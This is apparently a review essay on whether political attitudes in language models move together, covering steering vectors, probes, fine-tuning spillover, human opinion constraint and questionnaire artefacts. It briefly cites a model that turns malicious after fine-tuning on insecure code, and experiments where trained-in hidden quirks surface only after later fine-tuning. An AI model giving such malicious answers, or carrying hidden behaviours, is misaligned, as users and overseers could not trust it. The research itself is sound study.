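# Are political attitudes in language models entangled along shared directions?

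## What it means for political attitudes to be entangled

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its answers to questions about taxes, prisons or abortion usually lean left or right. Developers have several ways to change that lean, but they often change more than they intend. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further training on 200 right-leaning answers, all on economics and in dry academic prose. Its answers on criminal justice then moved 0.32 to the right on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

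Researchers call attitudes that move together like this "entangled". They use the word for at least four different claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

### Attitudes, activations and ways to change them

A language model's attitude is the stance its answers express on a political question. The term doesn't imply that the model believes anything, so a measured attitude is only as reliable as the method used to measure it. Graham and colleagues used three methods. They had a second language model grade the political lean of the trained model's free-text answers, had the trained model choose between a left-coded and a right-coded option, and used its answers to opinion-poll questions to place it nearer to Democrats or to Republicans. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of ideological mimicry, pairs a five-point agree/disagree scale with open-text answers,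 partly because language models show acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. This bias can look like entanglement. If most statements in a questionnaire lean left, a change that only makes a model more agreeable will shift its measured attitudes leftward on every issue at once. The result will look like spillover, a measured shift in an attitude that nobody targeted.

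A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the list through a stack of layers that mix in information from the surrounding text. The list at a given layer is called the activation. It often has more than a thousand entries (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, master's thesis) and can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a line through this space along which some property varies, such as sentiment or left–right leaning. To measure how strongly a text has the property, one multiplies each entry of the activation by the matching entry of the direction and adds up the results.

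Whether models represent properties along linear directions is an empirical question. The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis is that some properties have linear directions, and the strong version is that all do. The strong version is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. It also lists liberal or conservative perspective among the properties for which researchers have found a direction. The weak version is hard to refute, but it is also hard to draw conclusions from, because each success concerns one property in one model, at one layer, on one dataset. Finding a good direction for attitudes to tax, for example, does not guarantee that there is one for attitudes to abortion.

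Three tools recur throughout this research. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that predicts a property from activations. It measures and changes nothing. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model writes. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, write the operation as

h′ = h + α n̄ v

where h is the activation at the chosen layer, v is the direction scaled to length 1, α sets the strength, and n̄ makes strengths comparable from layer to layer. To obtain v they average the activations on prompts that express a behaviour, average those on prompts that suppress it, and subtract. Take the vector away and the original model is back. Fine-tuning, the method in the economics case, is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. It changes the model's weights, the stored numbers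 that determine all its computations, and the change stays.

### Four claims under one word

With these tools, the four claims look like this for tax and abortion:

- *Correlated answers:* where a model's answers lean right on tax, they tend to lean right on abortion too.
- *Overlapping directions:* the direction fitted on tax texts points partly the same way as the direction fitted on abortion texts.
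- *Steering spillover:* adding the tax vector changes what the model writes about abortion.
- *Training spillover:* fine-tuning on tax answers changes the answers on abortion.

Two existing definitions cover different items on this list. Braun gives a geometric definition of feature entanglement, in which two features are entangled if their directions are not perpendicular. He adds that a change along one direction then also changes the other feature. Trait entanglement, a newer and looser term, means that the presence of one trait affects the probability that another appears, whatever the geometry. The standard example is a model that, after fine-tuning on insecure code, also gives malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

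In the broad sense, attitudes or traits are entangled when changing one also changes another that was not targeted. Only tests of the two spillover claims measure this directly. Correlated answers and overlapping directions are indirect evidence of it, and experiments are needed to show how strong that evidence is.

### A worked example with two numbers

Suppose an activation had only two entries. Let the tax direction be (1, 0) and the abortion direction (0.6, 0.8), with higher readings along each meaning more right-wing. The usual measure of how closely two directions align is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for identical ones. Both directions here have length 1, so their cosine similarity is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.

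A text with activation (0.5, 1) has a tax reading of 0.5 and an abortion reading of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1. A push of 2 along the tax direction moves the activation to (2.5, 1). This raises the tax reading to 2.5, as intended, but also raises the abortion reading to 2.3. The abortion reading's increase of 1.2 equals the push times the cosine similarity (2 × 0.6), and it would be the same from any starting point. The same push would not change the abortion reading if the abortion direction were (0, 1), and would lower it by 1.2 if the direction were (−0.6, 0.8).

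Real activations have far more dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.016 of zero, so a value of 0.6 would not arise by chance. A value near zero, however, is expected for random directions. Lee and colleagues note that this weakened earlier evidence that models give separable concepts perpendicular directions, because random concepts are nearly perpendicular too.

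The arithmetic in the example covers only the readings. Extending it to what the model writes requires assuming that behaviour changes linearly with the reading, so that adding 1.2 to the abortion reading always changes the answers by the same amount. This assumption is reasonable within limits. Ong and colleagues steered three language models, keeping the strength within a range where the text did not degenerate, and scored each model on 67 behaviours. They found only minor departures from a straight line. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) cites evidence that steering raises the logarithm of a concept's probability linearly, but warns that the effects are less clear where the model's representation is not linear.

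Even if an effect is linear in log-odds, it is not linear in the share of answers. Suppose the abortion reading equalled the log-odds of a right-leaning answer. A rise of 1.2 would lift the share of such answers from 50% to 77%, but from 95% to only about 98%. The same spillover inside the model can therefore shift answers a lot on an issue where the model was undecided and very little on one where its answers were already lopsided.

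### Why none of the claims entails the next

Answers can be correlated even when their directions do not overlap, because the correlation depends on the texts as well as on the angle between the directions. Let x and y be the two entries of the activation, and let the tax reading be x and the abortion reading be y, so that the directions are perpendicular. If the texts come from party platforms, x and y may rise and fall together, and the readings will then correlate strongly even though the cosine similarity is zero. Overlapping directions can also give uncorrelated readings. With the overlapping directions of the example, the covariance of the two readings is 0.6 Var(x) + 0.8 Cov(x, y), which is zero when Cov(x, y) equals −0.75 Var(x). *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024), a paper on testing which concepts matter to a model's prediction, contains a lemma stating that whether two directions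 are perpendicular carries no information about whether the readings along them are statistically dependent.

Overlapping directions don't always cause steering spillover, although Braun's definition assumes they do, because the vector that writes a property into the activation can differ from the probe that reads it out. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes these vectors and shows that interference depends on the angle between one property's writing vector and the *other* property's probe. Suppose the writing vectors are still (1, 0) for tax and (0.6, 0.8) for abortion, but the model reads abortion attitudes with the probe (0, 1.25). This probe returns exactly 1 for the abortion vector and 0 for the tax vector. A push of 2 on tax therefore leaves the abortion reading unchanged, even though the two writing vectors still have a cosine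 similarity of 0.6. The original example got 1.2 because it used the same vector to write and read abortion attitudes.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) takes the distinction further. If we rescale an axis of the activation space so that every value on it doubles, the steering vector's entry on that axis doubles and the probe's entry halves. Such rescaling can change the angles between vectors. At certain points inside the attention mechanism, where the model compares tokens with one another, rescaling doesn't affect the model's outputs, so a cosine similarity measured there depends on an arbitrary choice of scale and tells us nothing about the model. This objection does not apply to the residual stream, the running activation that each layer adds to, where Ong and colleagues inject their steering vectors.

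Overlap between directions is a weak guide to the side effects of steering. In experiments by Ong and colleagues, similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Steering one model toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity, like any symmetric measure, cannot predict both effects because it has the same value whichever behaviour is steered. The experiments tested behaviours such as concision and refusal, so the percentage may well differ for political attitudes, but the limitation of symmetric measures would remain.

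Spillover can also occur after the overlap is removed. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained models on documents about invented characters with two quirks each, such as a love of owls and a love of acacia trees. Steering toward one quirk brought out the other, even after the researchers subtracted the overlap between the two quirks' directions.

Steering spillover does not establish how fine-tuning will affect other topics. Ong and colleagues add their vector at every token, so a question about abortion receives the same push as a question about tax. Fine-tuning can in principle change the weights so that only the tax answers differ, and whether it does depends on the examples and the training process. Two interventions that use the same material can even move answers in opposite directions. When Graham and colleagues put five of their right-leaning economics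 answers into GPT-4.1's prompt instead of training on the full set, its criminal-justice answers moved 0.11 to the left.

Training spillover can also occur without any earlier sign in a model's answers. After Hahm and colleagues trained their models on the documents alone, neither quirk appeared in any response to the test questions about the quirk that would be left out of fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the models on the other quirk, and the untrained one appeared in 23% to 93% of responses, depending on the character and the model. A survey of the models' answers before fine-tuning would have found nothing to correlate.

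### Three senses of "unrelated"

A spillover counts as a side effect only if the second attitude is unrelated to the first, but "unrelated" has three meanings that studies do not always separate.

Two positions are *logically independent* if holding one leaves a person free to accept or reject the other, as with views on capital gains tax and abortion. Some theory of steering starts from the assumption, set out in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), that concepts which do not interfere logically can be changed independently, and that their directions are perpendicular under a suitable measure of angle. In that ideal case, steering would have no side effects. But logic alone cannot establish this assumption, because it is about how models happen to be built.

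Two opinions are *uncorrelated among people* if knowing someone's view on one does not help predict their view on the other. When it does help, political scientists call the link *constraint*. Constraint can be strong even between logically independent positions, because parties and social groups bundle them. We might expect a model that learned from human writing to reproduce these bundles. Braun similarly notes that some entanglement may be inherent to the features. For example, toxic text usually has negative sentiment, so a direction for either will partly represent the other.

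Graham and colleagues use the sense *absent from the training data*. They checked with keyword filters and by hand that each dataset kept to its topic. They also added control questions with no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, and the answers to these barely changed. Absence is easy to verify in 200 examples but much harder to verify in the vast body of text that a model learned from earlier, and Hahm and colleagues show why this matters. They gave a model one set of documents that linked a first behaviour to a second, and another set that linked the second to a third. Fine-tuning on the first behaviour then brought out the third in 64% to 100% of responses, although no document had described those two together.

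In the economics case, the shift on criminal justice was a side effect because the training data didn't cover criminal justice. It was also a side effect by the logical standard, because an argument for lower corporate taxes implies nothing about prison sentences. Whether it was one by the standard of human opinion depends on the population. If people with right-leaning economic views also tend to favour harsher sentences, a model that imitates them would move somewhat to the right on criminal justice, and only movement beyond that needs further explanation.

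Tax and public spending show the opposite pattern. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on arguments for tax cuts that don't mention spending, and its answers on spending change too. This is spillover, but lower taxes imply lower spending if the budget is to balance. A model that argued for the tax cuts, a balanced budget and the old level of spending would contradict itself.

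## How political opinions go together in people and in models' survey answers

Research on constraint, the degree to which a person's political opinions go together, provides the human baseline for spillover in models. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that most people's opinions show little constraint, and he expected to find it mainly among people who follow politics.

Researchers now distinguish static from dynamic constraint. *Static constraint* is a correlation between opinions across people. *Dynamic constraint* means that changing a person's mind about one issue, such as taxes, causes their view of another, such as abortion, to change too. In a model, correlated answers correspond to static constraint and spillover to dynamic constraint.

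### One dimension for legislators, several for the public

Research on legislatures has strongly influenced the idea that political views fall along a single left–right line. DW-NOMINATE, a standard method for studying the US Congress, uses only legislators' yes-or-no votes on bills. It gives each legislator a position in a space and each vote two positions, one for each outcome. It assumes that legislators usually vote for the nearer outcome, with some random error, and searches for the positions that make the recorded votes most probable. One dimension usually accounts for most of the votes. Some political probes are trained to predict the legislators' DW-NOMINATE positions.

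Legislators' votes can line up for reasons other than preference. Their private views on tax and abortion could be completely unrelated, but if two opposing party leaderships dictated every vote, a legislator's vote on tax would still predict their vote on abortion perfectly, and one dimension would fit the whole record. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) cites Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014) for the point that, when parties are polarised, a single dimension can fit well even if legislators differ on several underlying issues.

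Andreou and Sirivianos studied people who aren't subject to party discipline, the users who rate fact-checking notes on the social network X. X's system places each rater on a single dimension. They refitted its basic model to 212.9 million ratings with a second dimension added, and it predicted unseen ratings better. The first dimension was left–right politics. The second, which they interpret as trust in institutions, was largely independent of the first.

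Surveys of the wider public show a similar pattern. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) combined existing surveys of 1.14 million people and estimated each person's position on up to four dimensions, including a social and an economic one. Across the 83 countries where social and economic positions could be correlated, the median correlation was −0.015, so in the median country a person's economic views barely predict their social views. The United States had the strongest correlation, at 0.70. In Austria the correlation was −0.47, which means that social conservatives there tend to be economically left-wing.

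Noisy measurement weakens correlations, but correcting for it leaves the correlation here practically zero. The usual correction divides the observed value by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. Here the reliabilities were 0.75 and 0.69, so the divisor is 0.72 and −0.015 becomes −0.021. The economic scale is the weaker part of the study because in many countries it uses a single question about redistribution. Austria's result is stronger evidence, with a median of ten economic questions per person.

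Converse's point that politically engaged people have more closely connected opinions held only in countries where social and economic views were clearly linked. In the eleven such countries with a measure of political interest, the median correlation between the two rose from 0.12 among the least interested third of people to 0.36 among the most interested. In other countries it stayed near zero at every level of interest. Party polarisation does not seem to explain which countries have the link. Across 80 countries, the correlation between how far apart the parties stood and how closely the public's views were linked was only 0.09.

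These correlations help us judge a model because they show how much spillover it would have if it imitated people faithfully. When we measure positions in standard deviations, the best linear guess at someone's social position is their economic position times the correlation. So we should expect someone one standard deviation right of average on economics to be 0.70 standard deviations more conservative than average on social issues in the United States, 0.47 more liberal in Austria, and average in the median country. A model that imitates Americans well in this respect could therefore imitate almost everyone else poorly.

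### Persuading people on one issue rarely moves the others

A correlation between two opinions across people doesn't show that changing one would change the other. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, tested this in survey experiments on members of the public and political elites, using treatments that changed one attitude and measuring whether related attitudes also changed. The related attitudes mostly didn't change, even among respondents whose opinions were statically constrained. The article's *Errata* correct the sign of one pooled estimate but don't change the conclusion that the indirect effect is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

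One possible reason is that researchers have looked for links in the wrong place. In *How we connect our political beliefs*, Mark Brandt, a psychologist interviewed by Grossmann, argues that beliefs which go together in a society need not be connected in any one person's head. For example, people who support abortion rights also tend to oppose the death penalty, but changing a person's mind on one might not change it on the other. In *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt therefore mapped the links between attitudes as a network and made preregistered predictions about which attitudes would change and by how much. They tested these predictions in two experiments over time, each with about 3,000 Americans. As their title indicates, the network helped predict which attitudes would change.

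The effects seem weak, however. Keskintürk (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, counts both teams' experiments as evidence that dynamic constraint is weak in the public and in elites. He adds that almost everyone who looks for it leaves disappointing results unpublished, so it may look more common in the literature than it is.

So in people, static constraint can be strong while dynamic constraint is close to absent. If models worked the same way, correlated answers would be poor evidence that changing one opinion changes others. But there is reason to expect models to differ. A person persuaded to want lower taxes keeps the same party, friends and upbringing, which stabilise their other opinions. A model instructed to favour lower taxes may start writing as a different kind of person, whose other opinions differ too.

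### How consistent models' answers are across issues

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models to answer 46 policy questions from a large US election survey as if they were voters. They scored each conservative answer +1 and each liberal answer −1, and measured inconsistency as the variance of each respondent's answers. If a share p of the answers is conservative, the variance is 4p(1 − p), which is 0 when every answer falls on the same side and 1 when the answers split evenly.

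The median voter scored about 0.79, which means that roughly 27% of their answers went against their general lean. Strong partisans averaged 0.61. The models averaged 0.60, which corresponds to about 18%, so the typical model was about as consistent as a strong partisan.

This measure captures how far the answers lean to one side, not how strongly they are linked. A model that leaned left on tax and on abortion for unrelated reasons would look just as consistent as a model in which the two attitudes were linked. Comparing models with one another doesn't help much either, because most have similar politics, which leaves little variation to correlate. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites an audit that placed 96.3% of models in the libertarian-left quadrant.

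There is good evidence that models inherit at least part of their political profile from their training data issue by issue. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied three families of open models whose training data are public. They classified documents in the training data as supporting or opposing eight policy positions, such as a larger welfare state or stricter migration rules. They then gave the models 239 statements, each in 72 combinations of wording and instruction, and repeated each combination 30 times. Across the eight policies, the stances in the data and those of the models correlated at 0.88. With only eight data points, however, a 95% confidence interval around 0.88 would run from about 0.46 to 0.98. The correlation also doesn't show whether the documents caused the stances, or whether training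 on one topic changes a model's stances on another.

Later training may shift a model's answers on many issues in the same direction. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three base models, which had only learned to predict text, with versions tuned to follow instructions. Two of the base models were near the political centre, and all three were at least as inconsistent as the median voter. The tuned versions were as consistent as strong partisans and 1.0 to 3.4 points further left than the base models, on a scale where strong Democrats average −3 and strong Republicans about 4.2.

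This result and the finding of Ceron and colleagues that most base models already matched their training data can both be true, because a correlation ignores the overall level of the stances. If a model's stance on all eight policies moved left by the same amount, its correlation with the data would stay at 0.88, but its answers would become more lopsided and so look more consistent.

Even the tuned models don't lean the same way on every issue. In Aldahoul and colleagues' data, Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found similar variation by having 7,434 Americans rate frontier models' free-text answers on 20 issues, instead of giving the models a questionnaire. On average, liberals approved of the default answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama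 more than conservatives did, but Grok leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others. On a few issues, most of the models leaned conservative.

### Predicting one stance from another

A more direct test gives a model some of a person's opinions and asks it to predict the rest. Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, using data from 5,775 users of a debating website. Nine fairly small open models predicted each user's most recent stances given the user's older stances, demographic details, both or neither. The researchers first removed older stances that nearly duplicated a test question. They scored the predictions with macro F1, which averages performance on "agree" and "disagree" and is near 50% for guessing.

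| Information given to the model | Mean macro F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 50.5% |
| Demographics | 56.0% |
| Earlier stances | 56.5% |
| Both | 57.8% |

The gains were modest, and on political questions earlier stances did no better than demographics. This doesn't show that the models know little about how political opinions go together, because the "demographics" included the user's self-declared political ideology, which summarizes many opinions in one word. The earlier stances covered all topics on the site, including the existence of God and the value of bishops in chess, so a user's list may have held very little about politics.

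In *Beyond Demographics*, Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024) used a human survey on 64 topics to find nine groups of topics on which people's opinions vary together. They then had a model play a survey respondent, gave it that person's opinion on one topic, and compared its answers on other topics with the human data. Giving the model only demographic details did not make its answers match people's. Giving it a single opinion greatly improved the match on topics in the same group, but not on topics outside it.

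This is the best evidence here that a model can reproduce where human opinions are linked and where they are not. It also shows that one stated opinion is enough to change a model's answers on other questions. Persuading people on one issue usually has less effect on their other opinions, but the two cases aren't quite comparable because the researchers were telling the model whom to imitate rather than trying to persuade it. A person asked to guess a stranger's views from one opinion would also adjust several guesses at once.

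### Whether models tie opinions together more tightly than people do

Studies of simulated respondents have produced mixed results. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, by Shi and Haupt, simulated philosophers' answers correlated too strongly across questions. In another, by Moon and colleagues, neither persona descriptions nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations found in the World Values Survey.

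How closely a model's policy choices follow left–right lines seems to depend heavily on whether the model receives an ideological label. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) had open models choose between pairs of policies in place of 1,991 Chileans who had already chosen between the same pairs. The prompt gave each person's demographic details and, in some conditions, their own placement on a numerical left–right scale. The researchers then tested how accurately they could classify each person as left or right from the choices and demographics. Accuracy was 67% with the real Chileans' choices and 93% with those of Qwen3-32B when the prompt included the left–right placement. Without it, accuracy for the models they tested fell to between 52% and 56%, slightly worse than always guessing the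 more common side.

So the model's choices followed the label much more closely than people's choices do. But adding the label lowered agreement with the real person in every comparison, and Qwen3-32B made the same choice as the real person only 52% of the time. In Chile, the model initially reversed the pattern, with proposals that appealed to its simulated left tending to appeal to the real right. Adding the words "extreme left" and "extreme right" to the ends of the scale raised the correlation between the human and simulated divisions from −0.44 to 0.41.

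The simulated people were also too alike. On a map of preferences fitted to the choices, their positions varied only 0.4% to 10.5% as much as those of real people in the main comparisons for Chile, France and Brazil. This is a separate problem from excessive coupling, because a population can have too little variety but the right correlations, or the reverse.

Longer persona descriptions also produce bundles of opinions. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models twelve such descriptions, each meant to shift either economic or social views. The models answered a 70-statement questionnaire in the tradition of the Political Compass, a popular online test. The personas shifted answers along the targeted axis, but often along the other axis too. Most answers were left-progressive or right-traditional, and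 few were left-traditional or right-progressive. Even in pilot tests that explicitly requested one of these rarer combinations, the models reached the common ones more readily.

In two models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview, going from a strong economic-left persona to a radical one made economic answers less left-wing, while answers on the social axis, which the persona didn't target, kept moving.

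In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found a related difficulty with eight open models. Giving the models a persona with left-wing economic views and authoritarian social views did not move most of them toward the authoritarian side. Yet the Austrian survey data suggest that a similar combination is common among real voters. A model that does not adopt it may be reproducing how opinions go together in the United States, where another country's pattern would be more accurate.

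In smaller models, political opinions do not always go together. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, added ideological labels to 200,000 persona descriptions and had seven open models take the Political Compass test. A right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction on both axes. A left-libertarian label moved three of the four smallest models to the right on economics, though the largest models moved left as intended.

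On this evidence, models link opinions too closely in some settings, mainly when the prompt names an ideology, but this doesn't establish a general rule. None of the persona experiments gave people the same instructions, and a person asked to play a radical leftist would probably also give left-wing answers across issues.

### How a questionnaire can create or hide the link

Some apparent coupling comes from the test rather than the model. The Political Compass has 62 statements and a secret scoring formula, which Debevc and colleagues reconstructed by submitting 372 sets of random answers and fitting the resulting scores. They found that 18 statements count toward the economic axis, 43 toward the social axis, and none toward both, so changing one answer cannot move both scores.

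Economic statements also carry more weight than social ones. Going from one extreme answer to the other moves the score by 1.11 points on average for an economic statement and 0.47 for a social one. Random answers therefore produce 2.5 times as much variance on the economic axis as on the social axis. Noise from random answers weakens any correlation between the axes, so a real link could go unnoticed.

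On this test, a model that always picks "strongly disagree" scores 0.0 on the economic axis and 4.36 toward authoritarian on the social axis, which runs from −10 to 10. An intervention that only made a model more inclined to disagree with everything would therefore appear to change its social attitudes but not its economic ones.

Debevc and colleagues guarded against such habits by varying the order of the options and their labels, so that a preference for the first option or for the letter A averages out to zero. But a model that ignores the statements then scores at the centre of the compass and looks like a moderate, and its scores on the two axes look independent because neither contains any political signal.

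Wording adds more noise. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, using direct questions, added arguments, reversed questions and other languages. The stance stayed the same across all wordings in 55% of the combinations of model and issue (118 of 216). Wording that shifts answers differently on each issue will weaken the measured links between issues, while using the same framing for every question can create such links. The size of the shift may also depend on which side the wording favours. In *Framing the Narrative*, wording in favour of a position moved models an average of 0.74 points from their baseline, compared with 0.23 for wording against it.

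Forced choice also complicates the persona results. Bućan and colleagues required one of five answers to every statement. Without a persona, the models chose "neutral" 38% of the time, and Qwen3.6 Max Preview did so 82% of the time. Under the most radical economic-left persona, the overall rate fell to 2%. If a model that usually answers "neutral" starts taking sides on everything, its economic and social scores can both move, even if the persona changed only its willingness to take sides. Free-text answers would help distinguish this from a change of opinion, but the study did not collect them.

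In the same study, the persona a model was told to adopt accounted for about 88% of the variance in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while differences between models accounted for less than 3%. The persona shares are high partly because the researchers wrote the personas to cover a wide range of political positions. Each persona also stayed in the prompt for all 70 statements, so it could influence both the economic and the social answers. The fact that these answers moved together shows that the models associate certain views with certain kinds of speaker, but not whether changing only one of those views would change the other.

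## One left–right direction or several

Questionnaire answers can be correlated because of the test's design or the speaker named in the prompt. Researchers have therefore also looked for political attitudes in models' activations, where all the attitudes might share one left–right direction or each might have its own.

Published results seem to support both a single left–right direction and several. Probes trained on US politicians find a left–right direction that predicts ideology well, but directions fitted separately to economic, diplomatic, civil and social views can differ considerably. These findings are compatible, and neither establishes how many directions there are.

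### A probe for lawmakers' ideology

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) used a four-step method to search Llama-2, Mistral and Vicuna, three open models with about 7 billion weights each.

1. They took the 552 politicians in their data on the 2019–2021 US Congress, a count that includes the president. For each one they asked the model to generate a statement by that person, and they began the answer themselves with "In 2019, [name] said that".
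2. They recorded the output of every attention head as the model read this prompt. An attention head is a component that gathers information from earlier tokens. These models have 32 heads in each of 32 layers, 1,024 in all, and each head outputs a list of 128 numbers.
3. For each head, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, the left–right position estimated from votes, from the 128 numbers.
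4. They fitted the formula on half of the politicians, tested it on the other half, swapped the halves and averaged the two results.

The fitting method is ridge regression. If x is a head's output for one politician and y is that politician's score, ridge regression chooses the list of weights θ that minimises

Σ (y − θ·x)² + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises large weights. Without the second term, a formula with 128 weights fitted to only 276 politicians would match many accidental patterns. Kim and colleagues set λ to 1 after trying several values. The resulting θ is a direction, and the prediction is the reading along it.

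Each head's score is the rank correlation between the predicted order of the politicians and the true order. The best head reached 0.854 in Llama-2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna, and many heads in the middle layers reached about 0.8. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised these correlations to 0.870, 0.864 and 0.885.

Party membership alone accounts for most of these numbers, so they are less impressive than they look. Suppose the two parties are equal in size and their scores don't overlap. A probe that separates the parties perfectly but orders the members of each party at random would have a rank correlation of 0.75. If the probe instead has a rank correlation of r within each party, the overall figure is 0.75 + 0.25r. On these assumptions, an overall figure of 0.85 corresponds to an r of about 0.4, so the probe is moderately good at ranking how extreme members are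 within their own party.

With 1,024 heads to choose from, some head might predict almost any label. Kim and colleagues checked this by training the same probes on altered scores. For Llama-2 they found:

| Label to predict | Rank correlation | Share of variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Original score, y | 0.854 | 0.821 |
| Cubed score, y³ | 0.842 | 0.613 |
| sin(10y) | 0.551 | 0.298 |
| Scores shuffled among politicians | 0.152 | 0.019 |

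The shuffled result is about what chance would produce for the best of 1,024 uninformative heads, so searching through many heads does not explain the real result. The sine rises and falls several times between the most liberal and most conservative scores, so some politicians with very different views get the same label. The probes predicted the sine much less well, so they cannot fit just any systematic label.

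Cubing the scores keeps the politicians in the same order but changes the distances between them. The lower R² doesn't by itself show that the heads encode the original distances, because a probe that detected only party would show a similar drop. If one party's scores were spread evenly from -0.7 to -0.2 and the other's from 0.2 to 0.7, that probe's R² would be 0.91 for the original scores and 0.60 for the cubed ones.

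Kim and colleagues also replaced the linear formula with a small neural network, which can fit curved relationships. The best head's rank correlation barely changed (0.855 for Llama-2, 0.838 for Mistral and 0.872 for Vicuna), so a straight line fits the left–right score about as well as a curve.

The models could still have memorised politicians' scores, which probably appear in their training data. To test whether the probes worked beyond politicians, the researchers prompted the models to write as 400 US news outlets and applied the probes without refitting them. The predictions correlated with Ad Fontes Media's ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.798 for Llama-2, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna. The direction therefore isn't specific to politicians' names.

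Llama-2's probes transfer much less well abroad, with a correlation of only 0.531 for 411 political parties around the world. The correlation was 0.92 in New Zealand and 0.85 in the United Kingdom, but weak or negative in some other countries. The probes may have learned how issues go together in American politics, a pattern that surveys show is unusual. Alternatively, the model may have less information about small foreign parties.

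### Why a good fit doesn't count the directions

A regression onto a single number returns a single direction, regardless of how many the model contains. Suppose an activation has two perpendicular entries, e for economic views and s for social views. If a politician's score is the average of e and s, the regression will return the weights (0.5, 0.5) and predict every score perfectly. A neural network could not predict the scores any better, because the relationship is already linear. The probe would also work on news outlets if their ratings average economic and social slant in the same way. A probe can therefore pass all these checks even when the model has two separate directions.

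Members of Congress are also a poor group for distinguishing economic from social positions, because the two are strongly correlated among them. A probe could ignore their social positions and still predict well. Ordinary users are more useful because their positions are less correlated. In three collections of chatbot conversations, *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found correlations of only 0.21 to 0.36 between the economic and social positions that people expressed.

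Tam (2026) also notes in *The Amplifying Mirror* that a probe establishes only that a boundary between the two groups exists. The direction behind it could be one broad political feature or a sum of many narrow ones. She trained probes on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to predict the author's party from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 18 the probe's AUC was 0.945, meaning that a randomly chosen Republican tweet would score higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The direction from the average Democratic activation to the average Republican one had an AUC of only 0.715.

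Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship has several dimensions, but it could also arise with only one. For example, one entry of the activation might contain the author's party plus the length of the tweet, while another contains only the length. The averages of the two parties differ only in the first entry, so the direction between them uses only that entry and picks up all the noise from length. A trained probe can subtract the second entry from the first and recover the party exactly.

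Her other evidence for several features is better. She used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Hers used 64 features out of 32,768. Of the ten features with the most weight in predicting party, five had recognisable political content. One responded to Republican messages about the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and another to Democratic messages about voting rights. For each of these two, the thirty tweets that activated the feature most all came from one party. So the single partisan direction looks like a sum of narrower themes, but sparse autoencoders are designed to break activations into small pieces and might also split one broad direction.

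### A direction for each area of politics

In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead fitted a separate direction for each of four political areas. They took the areas and their opposing sides from 8values, an online political quiz.

| Area | Left side | Right side | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | Jobs, taxes, banking |
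| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | World affairs, immigration, foreign policy, politics |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority | Civil rights, voting, guns, abortion, free speech |
| Society | Progress | Tradition | Technology, religion, education, culture, LGBTQ issues |

They collected 970 news headlines on these topics and had GPT-4o comment on each from both sides, guided by lists of keywords such as "progressive tax" for equality and "border control" for nation. This produced about 10,000 statements, which they fed to eight open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, each with 1 to 8 billion weights. They recorded the activation at the last token of each statement.

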